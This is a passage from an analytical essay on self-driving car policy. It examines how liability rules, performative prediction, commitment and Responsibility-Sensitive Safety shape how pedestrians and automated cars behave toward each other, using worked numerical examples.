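Legal liability can also influence behaviour, without requiring the car to put anyone at greater risk. In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell analysed how liability rules affect accidents that both sides can help prevent. Suppose an injury to a pedestrian costs 100. Its probability is 10 per cent if neither the car company nor the pedestrian takes care, 6 per cent if one does and 2 per cent if both do. Care costs the company 3 and the pedestrian 2. The total expected cost of care and injury is lowest when both take care, at 3 +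 2 + 2 = 7.

| Who pays for the injury | Company | Pedestrian | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always the pedestrian** | Careless | Careful | 8 |
| **Always the company** | Careful | Careless | 9 |
| **The company, but only if it was careless** | Careful | Careful | 7 |
| **The company, unless the pedestrian was careless** | Careful | Careful | 7 |

Under the last rule, a careless pedestrian would face an expected loss of 6, so spending 2 on care is worthwhile. The company then expects to pay 3 + 2 = 5 if it is careful and 6 if it is not.

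A car that always yields resembles the second rule, because it protects pedestrians whatever they do. The responsibility discount resembles the last rule. But a court can take months to find out whether a pedestrian was reckless, lost or a young child, while the Munich planner has a tenth of a second. An appeal can also return money that a court wrongly awarded. Money never fully makes up for a serious injury, so real pedestrians have a reason to be careful even when the company always pays.

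Shavell also found that none of these rules gives both sides the right incentive to limit how much they do something, as opposed to how carefully they do it. For example, if a company pays only when it is careless, a careful company has no reason to consider the extra injuries caused by putting more cars on the road.

Liability can distort the weights too. Lim and Taeihagh note that US courts may base damages on the income that a victim's family has lost, so a company could save money by making its cars more careful in rich districts. If a death costs the company $4 million in one district and $1 million in another, a planner that minimises legal costs would brake in the first district at a quarter of the risk needed to make it brake in the second.

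## Performative prediction: when the rule changes the behaviour it was fitted to

A company that notices people reacting to its cars will probably collect new data and refit its harm-allocation rule. The refitted rule changes people's behaviour again, so the new data go out of date too. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses when this cycle settles on a stable rule and how good that rule is. Its main example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

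The problem is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. According to a survey also titled *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), three economists answered him in 1954 by proving that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after publication.

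Some forecasts bring about what they predict, and others prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A car that predicts a waiting pedestrian will stay on the kerb, and therefore keeps going, resembles the first example.

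### Stable and optimal rules

Perdomo and colleagues describe people's reactions with a distribution map. For each rule θ, the map gives D(θ), the distribution of situations that arise once the rule is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the cost of the rule in situation z, the rule's performative risk is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over situations z drawn from D(θ)

Despite its name, performative risk can include delay and discomfort as well as injuries.

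The optimal rule has the lowest performative risk. A stable rule is the best one for the situations it produces itself, so a company that refits it to new data gets the same rule back. Repeated retraining means refitting over and over, each time choosing the rule that would have cost least in the situations produced by the previous one:

θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ(current))

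Viewed as a leader-follower game, the optimal rule is the leader's best commitment. A stable rule is more like a Nash equilibrium, because it is a best response to what people are already doing.

### One street and one setting

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real street. A fleet of cars has a single setting, its caution x, which runs from 0 to 1. People step out in front of the cars z times a minute, and they do so more often when the cars are more cautious:

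z = 0.2 + 0.5x

The cost to the company and everyone else is

cost = ½(x − z)² + 0.1z

The first part is zero when caution matches the rate at which people step out. Too little caution leads to collisions, and too much leads to needless braking. The second part increases each time someone steps out, because even a suitably cautious car then has to brake.

An engineer who treats z as fixed will set x equal to z, because that removes the first part of the cost and the second part seems beyond the engineer's control. The table shows what happens if the company starts with no caution and retrains repeatedly.

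| Round | Caution (x) | Stepping out (z) | Cost the engineer expects | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 0.200 | – | 0.040 |
| **1** | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| **2** | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| **3** | 0.350 | 0.375 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| **Eventually** | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Retraining settles at x = 0.4, where z is also 0.4. This rule is stable, and the engineer's forecast is now correct, but the loss is 0.040, the same as with no caution.

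To find the optimal rule, we put people's reaction into the cost before minimising it:

PR(x) = ½(0.5x − 0.2)² + 0.02 + 0.05x

The slope of this curve is 0.25x − 0.05, which is zero at x = 0.2, where z is 0.3 and the cost is 0.035. The company had this rule after the first round of retraining but abandoned it because the new data seemed to show that the cars were not cautious enough.

The data at x = 0.4 would not reveal the mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers because the evidence a stable rule produces never counts against it. Records of who crosses at the San Francisco crosswalk could mislead a company in the same way.

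### The direct part and the reaction part

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into how well a rule fits current conditions and how much it changes those conditions. The same split applies when a new rule replaces an old one.

Direct part = cost of the new rule with the old behaviour − cost of the old rule with the old behaviour

Reaction part = cost of the new rule with the new behaviour − cost of the new rule with the old behaviour

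The total change in harm is the sum of the rule's direct effect and the effect of people's reactions to it. A new rule causes net harm when those reactions add more harm than the rule directly prevents.

| Change in caution | Direct part | Reaction part | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From 0 to 0.2** | −0.0200 | +0.0150 | −0.0050 |
| **From 0.2 to 0.3** | −0.0050 | +0.0063 | +0.0013 |
| **From 0.4 to 0.2** | +0.0200 | −0.0250 | −0.0050 |

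In the first row, people's reaction cancels three quarters of the saving, but the extra caution is still worthwhile. In the second, it cancels more than the whole saving. The change in the last row looks harmful until people adjust.

The test of the Munich planner used fixed traffic, so it measured only the direct part and could not have distinguished the first row from the second.

### When retraining settles down

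Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always leads to a single stable rule if

sensitivity × smoothness / convexity < 1

Sensitivity is the most that people's behaviour can change for each unit of change in the rule. Smoothness measures how much a change in behaviour can shift the slope of the loss curve, and with it the best rule. Convexity measures how sharply the loss rises as the rule moves away from its best value. A sharper rise limits how far the refitted rule moves when behaviour changes.

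In the street example, sensitivity is 0.5. The slope of the cost with respect to x, with behaviour held fixed, is x − z. This slope changes by 1 for each unit of either z or x, so smoothness and convexity are both 1. The product is 0.5, and each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable rule, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

Now suppose that people react more strongly, so that z = 0.2 + 1.2x. The product is 1.2. Retraining from zero gives x = 0.2, then 0.44, then 0.728, and then reaches the upper limit of 1. At that limit, people step out 1.4 times a minute, and the loss is 0.220, up from 0.040 at x = 0. Full caution is a stable rule because retraining would raise x further if the limit allowed it. But the loss rises throughout the range from x = 0 to x = 1, so full caution is the worst setting and no caution is the optimal one.

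In other cases retraining never settles on one forecast. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples works like a navigation app that forecasts how busy a side road will be, from 0 for empty to 1 for full. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, every driver avoids the road and it stays empty. If the forecast is lower, every driver takes the road and it fills up. Retraining therefore alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0. No forecast is stable, although 0.5 is optimal.

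Even when retraining converges, the result may be far from the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between a stable rule and an optimal one is at most

2 × L × sensitivity / convexity

where L is the most that the cost can change for each unit of change in behaviour. In the first version of the street example, L is 0.8, so the limit is 0.8. The actual distance is 0.2, and on a scale from 0 to 1 a limit of 0.8 says very little. If the slope of people's reaction were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the limit would be 0.07, and the company could safely treat the stable rule as nearly optimal.

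### Why stable rules can be hard to find

When the product reaches 1, retraining may fail, though another method might still find a stable rule. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just above 1, finding a stable rule is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with arbitrary payoffs, a problem for which computer scientists do not expect an efficient method. The more precise the answer has to be, the closer to 1 this difficulty starts.

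The result holds even for a loss of ½(x − z)² and a straight-line reaction, much as in the street example, but only when the rule has two or more parameters. With one parameter, a company can try values across the range. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the number of rounds of refitting grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This might be a problem for a neural network such as EthicAR, which has many parameters, but not for a planner with four weights. Real pedestrians may react in simpler ways than the worst case.

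Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining reaches a stable rule in a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In the navigation example, the app's forecasts approach 0.5 if it refits to its whole history.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the hardness result by letting the company choose between rules at random. In each round, the company refits to all its past data and keeps the resulting rule. Whenever it needs a rule, it picks one of those it has kept at random. They prove that, for a strongly convex loss, this mixture approaches stability however people react. After T rounds, the company could expect to gain at most an amount roughly proportional to 1/T by switching to any single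 rule, if people's behaviour stayed the same.

The guarantee covers only stability. Farina and Perdomo note that in some cases a stable solution has the highest performative risk of all, as full caution does when the slope is 1.2. Refitting to the whole history would slow the cars' move to full caution but not prevent it.

Several companies can also destabilise one another, because pedestrians learn from every automated car they meet. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier stability condition from Adhyyan Narang and colleagues. Each company has a value ρ, which is its sensitivity times its smoothness, divided by its convexity, and the square root of the sum of the ρ² must be below 1. Three companies with a ρ of 0.6 would each meet the condition alone, but together they reach 1.04. Farina and Perdomo show that mixtures remain stable with several companies too, provided that every company uses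 a suitable retraining method.

### People who act to change the prediction

The street example leaves out why people step out more often. In strategic classification, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction, people deliberately change what a model observes about them to get a better decision. Someone whose original features are x₀ chooses new features x′ to maximise

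benefit of the decision at x′ − cost of changing from x₀ to x′

At a crosswalk, the relevant feature might be how far someone has stepped into the road, and a car might stop for anyone at least s metres out. If getting the car to stop saves a pedestrian 4 seconds, and each metre into the road feels as bad as losing 5 seconds, people who want to cross will step out that far when 5s < 4, or s < 0.8.

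If s is 0.3, people who want to cross take a small step, and so does someone looking for a bus. The company can avoid stopping for the person looking for a bus by raising s to 0.7, but people who want to cross must then put themselves in more danger, equivalent to 3.5 seconds each. Researchers call this the social burden of a rule. A wheelchair user who finds each metre twice as unpleasant will go no further than 0.4 metres, so the car would no longer stop for them.

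Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe several problems with models that assume everyone is perfectly rational and knows the rule. Such models predict abrupt changes in behaviour, like the one here at 0.8 metres, while a real crowd would change gradually. Stable rules can also cease to exist as soon as some people do not act strategically. Rules that are optimal under these assumptions place a greater social burden on people than rules derived from a broad class of alternative assumptions. In the crosswalk example, the company sorts people best with a threshold just under 0.8 metres, which is also where those who cross face the most danger.

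### Performative reinforcement learning

A car makes a long series of choices, and people's reactions affect which situations it meets next. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended performative prediction to policies that make such a series of choices. One of its motivating examples is an automated vehicle that changes how pedestrians and other cars behave, and so ends up driving in conditions its designers did not expect.

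Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed environment. In performative reinforcement learning, the policy affects both the rewards and the chances of moving from one situation to another. Let V(π, π′) be the total reward of policy π in the environment that policy π′ produces. A policy π is stable if no other policy earns more in the environment that π produces. A policy π is optimal if it has the highest V(π, π), its total reward in the environment it produces.

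Mandal and colleagues show the difference with a tiny example. The agent chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, and the rewards depend on θ:

reward for a = ½ − εθ

reward for b = ½ + εθ

We could read a as going first when two cars reach a junction together, and b as giving way. If the car sometimes goes first, other drivers approach more carefully, and giving way becomes smoother. With ε = 0.2, a car that always gives way earns 0.5 each time, and this policy is stable. A car that goes first a quarter of the time earns 0.45 when it does and 0.55 when it gives way, or 0.525 on average. An engineer who looked at those results would conclude that giving way is better and switch to it completely, which would lower the average to 0.5.

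Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable policy if the objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few situations and actions. The penalty keeps the policy from changing too much between rounds. With ten situations, sensitivities of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, their formula requires a penalty of about 2 million, which would far outweigh rewards of around 1. The proof gives a sufficient condition, so a much smaller penalty may work in practice. Mandal and colleagues tested retraining on a grid with two agents, one of which adapted to the other.

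### When people take months to adapt

These results assume that people adjust fully before the next round. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models an environment that depends on its own past as well as on the current policy.

When people adjust slowly, a bad change can look good at first. On the street with a slope of 0.5, suppose the company raises caution from 0.2 to 0.3, and each month people close a fifth of the gap between their current and eventual behaviour. After one month, the cost has fallen from 0.035 to 0.031. It stays below its old level for seven months, so the company would approve the change after a six-month trial, but it rises above that level in the eighth month and settles at 0.036.

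One remedy is to keep each policy in use for several rounds before refitting. Rank and colleagues also developed a method that combines data from several of those rounds, so it needs less data from each. In their simulations, it converged much faster than earlier methods.

### A method for reaching the optimal policy

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first method that provably reaches an optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. Retraining compares policies in the environment that the current policy has produced. The new method tries slightly different policies and lets each one produce its own environment. It then uses the differences in reward to choose the direction of a small change to the policy.

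On the example street, a company at the stable setting of 0.4 would try 0.35 and 0.45. Once people had adjusted, the costs would be 0.0378 and 0.0428. The slope is (0.0428 − 0.0378) / 0.1 = 0.05, so less caution would lower the cost. At the optimal setting of 0.2, trials of 0.15 and 0.25 would both give a cost of 0.0353, so the company would stop adjusting the setting.

The proof requires people to react smoothly and the car to meet every kind of situation often enough. It also requires the objective to include a bonus for choosing actions at random, which must be larger when people are more sensitive to the policy. The method therefore finds the best policy for a combination of reward and randomness, which may not be the safest policy.

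The number of trials needed is a bigger obstacle. It grows roughly with the fourth power of the accuracy, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many trials. In Chen and Huang's simulation, each trial took only computer time, and the method did better than repeated retraining. On a street, each trial would mean deploying a policy and waiting for people to get used to it. If that took eight months, even one pair of trials in the same city would take 16 months.

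### Measuring the reaction

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by how much the designer knows about the distribution map. A designer who knows it well enough to simulate people's reactions can do all the retraining on a computer. For cars, this would take a realistic model of how pedestrians learn over months, but the pedestrian studies described earlier lasted at most one session.

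The company can check fairly easily whether a rule is stable by collecting data under the rule, refitting it and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether a rule is optimal means comparing it with every other rule, each in the conditions it would produce.

Data from one setting cannot do this. On the street, the company observes that z is 0.4 when x is 0.4. This fits the line z = 0.2 + 0.5x, but it also fits a street where people step out 0.4 times a minute whatever the cars do. If people do react, cutting caution to 0.2 lowers the cost by 0.005. If they don't, it raises the cost from 0.040 to 0.060. If p is the probability that people react, the cut is worthwhile on average only if

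0.005p > 0.020(1 − p), which means p > 80 per cent

A company that is only fairly confident that people will become more careful should therefore leave the setting alone.

Varying the rule at random would provide better evidence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that randomised predictions can let a company separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the circumstances that led to it, if the company records the predictions. To measure a slow reaction, the company would have to vary the rule between whole districts or cities, because people who see identical cars behave differently will respond to the mixture of behaviours.

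A company may be able to reject some rules without a trial. If it knows the most that behaviour could change when the rule changes, it can use data from one rule to put an upper limit on how good another could be. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses such limits to discard bad rules. This would be valuable for cars, where every trial exposes people who never agreed to take part. The method depends on correctly estimating how strongly people react to a change of rule, and if the estimate is too low, the company could discard the best rule.

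### Who is behind the average

The reaction line on the example street is an average. Suppose that half the pedestrians are small children or people who cannot tell how cautious the cars are, and that they step out at a rate of 0.2 whatever the setting. The other half react twice as strongly as the average and step out at a rate of 0.2 + x. Suppose also that the chance of injury when someone steps out is proportional to 1 − x. The table compares the stable setting with the optimal one.

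| Group | Injury index at x = 0.4 | Injury index at x = 0.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People who don't react** | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | +33% |
| **People who react** | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | −11% |
| **Average** | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0% |

The optimal rule leaves the average injury rate unchanged but shifts injuries from people who can adjust to people who cannot. The cost formula does not capture this shift because it uses only the average rate of stepping out. A company could add a cost term for each group, but it would then need a separate reaction line for each.

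Adding a fairness requirement may not be enough. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Lydia Liu and colleagues on lending, where an unpaid loan also harms the borrower. In that work, common fairness requirements did not always leave a disadvantaged group better off in the long run than no requirement. The equality term in the Munich formula could have the same weakness, because it compares people's risks over the next two seconds and does not account for how they will behave in the long run.

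### Steering people

An optimal rule can reduce its loss by changing people's behaviour instead of serving them better. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads is 70 per cent plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of 72.2 per cent is stable and exactly right. The optimal forecast is 75 per cent, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5 per cent of the time. Overstating the chance makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which more than makes up for the error. A fleet could similarly make pedestrians easier to predict by driving so forcefully that nobody dares to step out.

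On the example street, the charge of 0.1z counts every crossing as a nuisance, and the formula leaves out what people gain by crossing. If each crossing is worth 0.1 to the person who makes it, the gain cancels the charge and only ½(x − z)² remains. The optimal setting is then 0.4, the same as the stable one, and cutting caution to 0.2 makes things worse. If the company instead doubles the charge to 0.2z because delays annoy its passengers, the optimal setting is zero. The optimal setting therefore depends on whose gains and losses the company counts.

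A company's gain from steering people depends on its performative power, which is Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's term for the average amount by which it can change people's behaviour. Fybish and Susnjak warn that companies with a lot of this power can push people towards whatever is most profitable. Competition can limit this power. In a simple model described by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, two companies offering identical services have none, because users who dislike one company's rule can switch to the other. Robotaxi passengers can switch in this way, but pedestrians cannot choose which companies' cars drive down their street.

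## When committing to a rule in advance helps

If a company keeps adjusting its rule to people's latest behaviour, they can't predict the rule well enough to coordinate with it. A fixed rule can sometimes make everyone better off just by being predictable.

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk where someone is waiting. If the car stops and the pedestrian trusts it enough to set off as soon as it slows, they lose 3 seconds in total. If the pedestrian waits until the car has halted, they lose 7 seconds. If the car drives on, the pedestrian loses 5 seconds and the car loses none. A planner that minimises the total delay in each encounter will stop for the trusting pedestrian and drive past the wary one. But pedestrians who see cars drive past become wary, so the planner then stops for fewer of them.

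A rule of always stopping at crosswalks can break this circle. Compared with driving on, stopping adds 2 seconds per encounter at first but saves 2 seconds once people trust the cars. A planner that evaluates each encounter separately would never choose to stop at first, because the savings come only in later encounters.

### Gaining by giving up a choice

Commitment can also help one side at the other's expense. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

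Like the leader's commitment in Conitzer's example, the bet has to be visible and binding. Schelling points out that the seller might undo it by paying the third party to release the buyer. Another way to commit is to send an agent that cannot change its instructions. A driverless car is such an agent, since bystanders cannot change its instructions by arguing with it. But the company can change them, so people who dislike the rule can pressure the company or its regulator instead.

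If both sides commit, they may get stuck. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller each posting a binding offer before the other's letter arrives, which leaves them with incompatible positions and no sale. Cars from two companies would have the same problem if they met on a narrow road and neither ever backed up. Right-of-way rules help because both sides know in advance who should give way.

### Why the best plan may not last

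A commitment is hard to keep if breaking it later would be better for everyone. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) analysed this problem, known as time inconsistency, in economic policy. One of their examples is a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain.

Suppose houses on a flood plain would be worth 5 million dollars to their owners, a flood would cause 20 million in damage, and a dam would cost taxpayers 8 million. The government announces that it will not build a dam. If people believed this, they would stay away, because they would expect to lose more than they gained. But once the houses are there, a dam costs less than a flood, so the government builds one. People foresee this and build the houses. Society ends up 3 million worse off than if the plain had stayed empty, even though building the dam was the right decision once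 the houses were there.

In a simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's proof, let π be the policy, x what people do beforehand, and S the total benefit to society. A government that decides after people have acted treats x as fixed, and chooses the π at which a small change would no longer help:

∂S/∂π = 0

A government that can commit beforehand also counts how the policy people expect will change x:

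∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x × dx/dπ) = 0

The extra term is the effect of people's reaction to the expected policy. The two policies are the same only if people don't react or their reaction doesn't change the total.

In the terms of performative prediction, the first policy is like a stable rule and the second is like an optimal one. Kydland and Prescott also considered what happens when policymakers repeatedly re-estimate their model of the economy and adjust the policy. In some of their models, the policy never converged, and the repeated adjustments made the economy less stable. In most, the process converged on a policy that was the best response to current conditions but worse than the best policy that policymakers could have committed to in advance.

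This problem can arise even when people can't predict the policy perfectly. Pedestrians, for example, need to know only that a car usually stops, not how its software works.

### A threat that people have no reason to believe

Suppose a company announces that its cars will not stop for people who cross between crosswalks. If everyone believed this, they would walk to a crosswalk, and the company would never have to carry out the threat. But if someone steps out 50 metres ahead of a car that can easily stop, braking would delay the car by only a few seconds, while driving on could kill the pedestrian. Braking is clearly better, and the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others requires it. The pedestrian can work this out before stepping off the kerb, so the announcement has little effect.

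Engineers could make the threat credible by programming the car to ignore people outside crosswalks. That would deliberately create a risk of collision and raise all the same objections as Fox's proposal. Even then, people might expect a court or regulator to make the company change the software after the first death.

A promise to stop at crosswalks is easier to keep than a threat, because once a pedestrian has relied on it and stepped out, stopping is also the best thing to do. The company may be tempted to break the promise while the pedestrian is still waiting, but keeping it causes only a short delay, and police or passers-by can see when a car fails to stop. Commitment is therefore more useful for giving people good reason to trust than for frightening them.

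### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A fixed rule can specify how a car must drive instead of how it should weigh different people's harm. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such a rule at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. They call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It is a mathematical version of five common-sense rules:

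- Don't hit anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where you can't see well.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

To avoid hitting the car in front, an RSS car has to keep a distance of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car may accelerate by up to a. It then brakes by at least b, while B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the front car's shortest stopping distance.

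Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake by at least b after its response time, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the rear car will then never hit the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. Before any collision the gap must first become unsafe, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed that no such collisions occur, using KeYmaera X, software that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems.

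The proof depends on what the car assumes about others. With a B of 6 instead of 8, the safe distance falls to 21 metres, but the car could crash if the driver in front brakes harder than that. If the car assumed that the one in front could stop instantly, it would need 39.75 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because overly cautious ones would block traffic. Setting them also allocates harm, since a lower B saves everyone time but puts the people in both cars at more risk when someone brakes unusually hard.

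### Right of way is given, not taken

Under RSS, a car with the right of way must still avoid hitting someone if it can. For example, when another car is stuck in a junction after its light has turned red, a driver with a green light must brake if there is enough distance to avoid hitting it.

The same applies to pedestrians. If someone is waiting at a red light, the car may assume they will stay on the pavement and drive at normal speed. It must brake if they step out while it can still stop safely, but it is not responsible for hitting them if they step out too late. With the values above, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 39.75 metres to stop, so someone who steps out 45 metres ahead can count on it to brake, even though it has priority.

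RSS therefore doesn't depend on a threat that a car would have to carry out on purpose. Someone who steps out too late is in danger because the car needs distance to stop. But people can still take the right of way by stepping out early enough, so the rule doesn't solve Millard-Ball's problem of pedestrians who no longer wait for cars.

Its assumptions also suit some pedestrians better than others. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that someone standing still could start moving in any direction, accelerate for half a second and then stop. The car must be able to stay outside a half-metre circle around them. A small child who keeps running would leave that circle.

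*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation not to drive aggressively, combined with permission to drive assertively, and notes that the boundary between the two depends on what a society accepts. What counts as reasonable may change if people become used to stepping out in front of cars.

### RSS and current standards

The engineering organisation IEEE took a more general approach in its standard 2846 (2022), which sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) asks whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment, or would rely on experience to judge what is reasonably foreseeable. The standard is technology-neutral, so developers can use RSS or another model.

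In April 2025 the group published a guide to applying the standard, and in May 2026 it published an amendment covering more scenarios and road users, according to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026). Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia are among the group's eight voting members, but Mobileye is not. The standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee safety, according to the group's web page, IEEE's *WG*.

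What is reasonably foreseeable may depend on the cars themselves, so a standard based on observed behaviour could move towards a stable rule that is far from optimal.

### Choosing before the journey

People may also choose more considerate rules when they decide in advance. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, compared people who programmed a simulated car with people who drove it themselves.

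Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans each played a ten-round game with three other people. In each round, participants decided whether to turn on the air conditioning when their car stopped. Turning it on made their ride more comfortable, while leaving it off saved energy and benefited everyone. Half the participants chose in the moment and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed the car were more likely to leave the air conditioning off.

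The Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019) reports on a study with 1,225 participants in total. Gratch had expected that acting through a machine might make people more selfish, but people who programmed their machines in advance made less selfish decisions. The researchers concluded that programming in advance made the immediate reward less prominent in people's minds. The effect also appeared in an abstract version of the game, without cars.

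In one experiment, people remained more cooperative even though they could change their minds at any time. The benefit seems to come from thinking ahead rather than from being unable to change course. A company could therefore revise its rule periodically without necessarily losing the benefit.

However, a decision about air conditioning is very different from a choice between two people's safety, and these participants programmed their own cars. De Melo expects governments, manufacturers and the people who control the vehicles to share such decisions in practice, and their interests may conflict. A manufacturer that sets the weights a year in advance may still be thinking about sales. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* also found more cooperation when people acted through artificial agents, but notes that results in this field seem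 to depend on the situation.

### One car or the whole fleet

Even a simple rule can have different effects depending on whether it applies to each car separately or to all of them together. In *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Yew (2021) imagine four pedestrians stranded on a busy highway. Two self-driving cars, A and B, are heading towards them and cannot stop. Each car can go left, go straight, or turn right into a bus. The table shows who dies in each case.

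| | B goes left | B goes straight | B turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A goes left** | The pedestrians | Passengers in both cars | Passengers in B and a bus |
| **A goes straight** | Passengers in both cars | The pedestrians | Passengers in B and a bus |
| **A turns right** | Passengers in A and a bus | Passengers in A and a bus | Passengers in both cars and both buses |

In 2016, a Mercedes-Benz manager said that a car should prioritize saving the people inside it. The company later retracted this, explaining that German law does not allow choosing one person over another. Naumov and Yew use the original policy as an example of a rule that forbids a car to choose certain death for its own passengers when it has an alternative. In their example, the rule excludes turning right, which would certainly kill the passengers, but allows turning left or going straight, because the result of each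 depends on the other car.

Suppose both cars follow this rule and decide together. If the rule applies to each car separately, they may still choose a head-on collision, because neither car's action alone makes the collision certain. If the rule applies to their joint decision, they must both go left or both go straight, and the pedestrians die. Naumov and Yew think the Mercedes policy was meant for individual cars. A fleet-wide version might sacrifice one Mercedes passenger to save two in another Mercedes, which would break the promise to protect the person in the car.

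Cars that run identical software can end up following a fleet policy that nobody wrote. If both cars are programmed to go straight whenever the rule leaves a choice, the pedestrians always die. If each chooses left or straight at random with equal odds, the pedestrians die half the time and the passengers in both cars die the other half. An engineer who tested one car at a time could miss this difference.

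Limits on ordinary risks have a similar problem. Suppose each car is allowed to expose a cyclist to a one-in-a-million risk each time it passes. If the fleet's cars pass the same cyclist 50 times a day on 200 days a year, the cyclist's total risk can reach about 1 per cent a year, even though no car has broken its limit. A limit for the whole fleet could prevent this, but the company would need to estimate how risk builds up along each street.

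Some evidence suggests that cars should share a rule. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared traffic in which all cars were equally courteous with traffic in which courtesy varied around the same average. Traffic performed better when courtesy was equal, for both selfish and altruistic strategies. The simulation didn't measure whether people learned to trust the cars. But pedestrians who can't tell two companies' cars apart will respond to the mix of both, so one company's promise to stop is less useful if its competitor's cars don't stop.

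### Making the rule depend on conduct

A rule fixed in advance can still prescribe different responses for different circumstances, as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains for policy rules. The traffic planner by Shu and colleagues does this by scoring right of way between −1 and 1. A pedestrian on a crosswalk gets 1, and a driver facing a red light gets −1. These conditions are public and apply to everyone in the same position.

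A conditional rule could also encourage people to use crosswalks. Cars could stop for anyone waiting at a crosswalk and brake for anyone already in the road, but drive past people waiting elsewhere at the kerb. Driving past them injures nobody, so the company has little reason to abandon the rule later. If finding a gap in traffic takes 30 seconds and walking to the crosswalk takes 20, people in a hurry will use the crosswalk. Someone who needs 40 seconds for the same walk benefits less, and people can still make the cars stop by stepping into the road.

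Treating people according to their past behaviour could deter those who repeatedly block cars. But the cars would have to recognise individuals, and anyone the software misidentified might never find out why cars kept driving past.

### Lower speeds and physical separation

Lower speeds protect people whether or not they react to the cars. With the RSS values above, a car needs 34.9 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 15.3 metres from 30 km/h. Slower cars may encourage more people to step out, but even if twice as many did so, at distances spread evenly along the road, fewer would be too close for the car to stop than at 50 km/h. The lower speed lengthens the trip by up to 48 seconds per kilometre.

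A speed limit is easy to publish and protects children and people who cannot see or hear the car. If it applied only to automated cars, some passengers might go back to driving themselves. A limit for all vehicles would avoid this and treat drivers equally.

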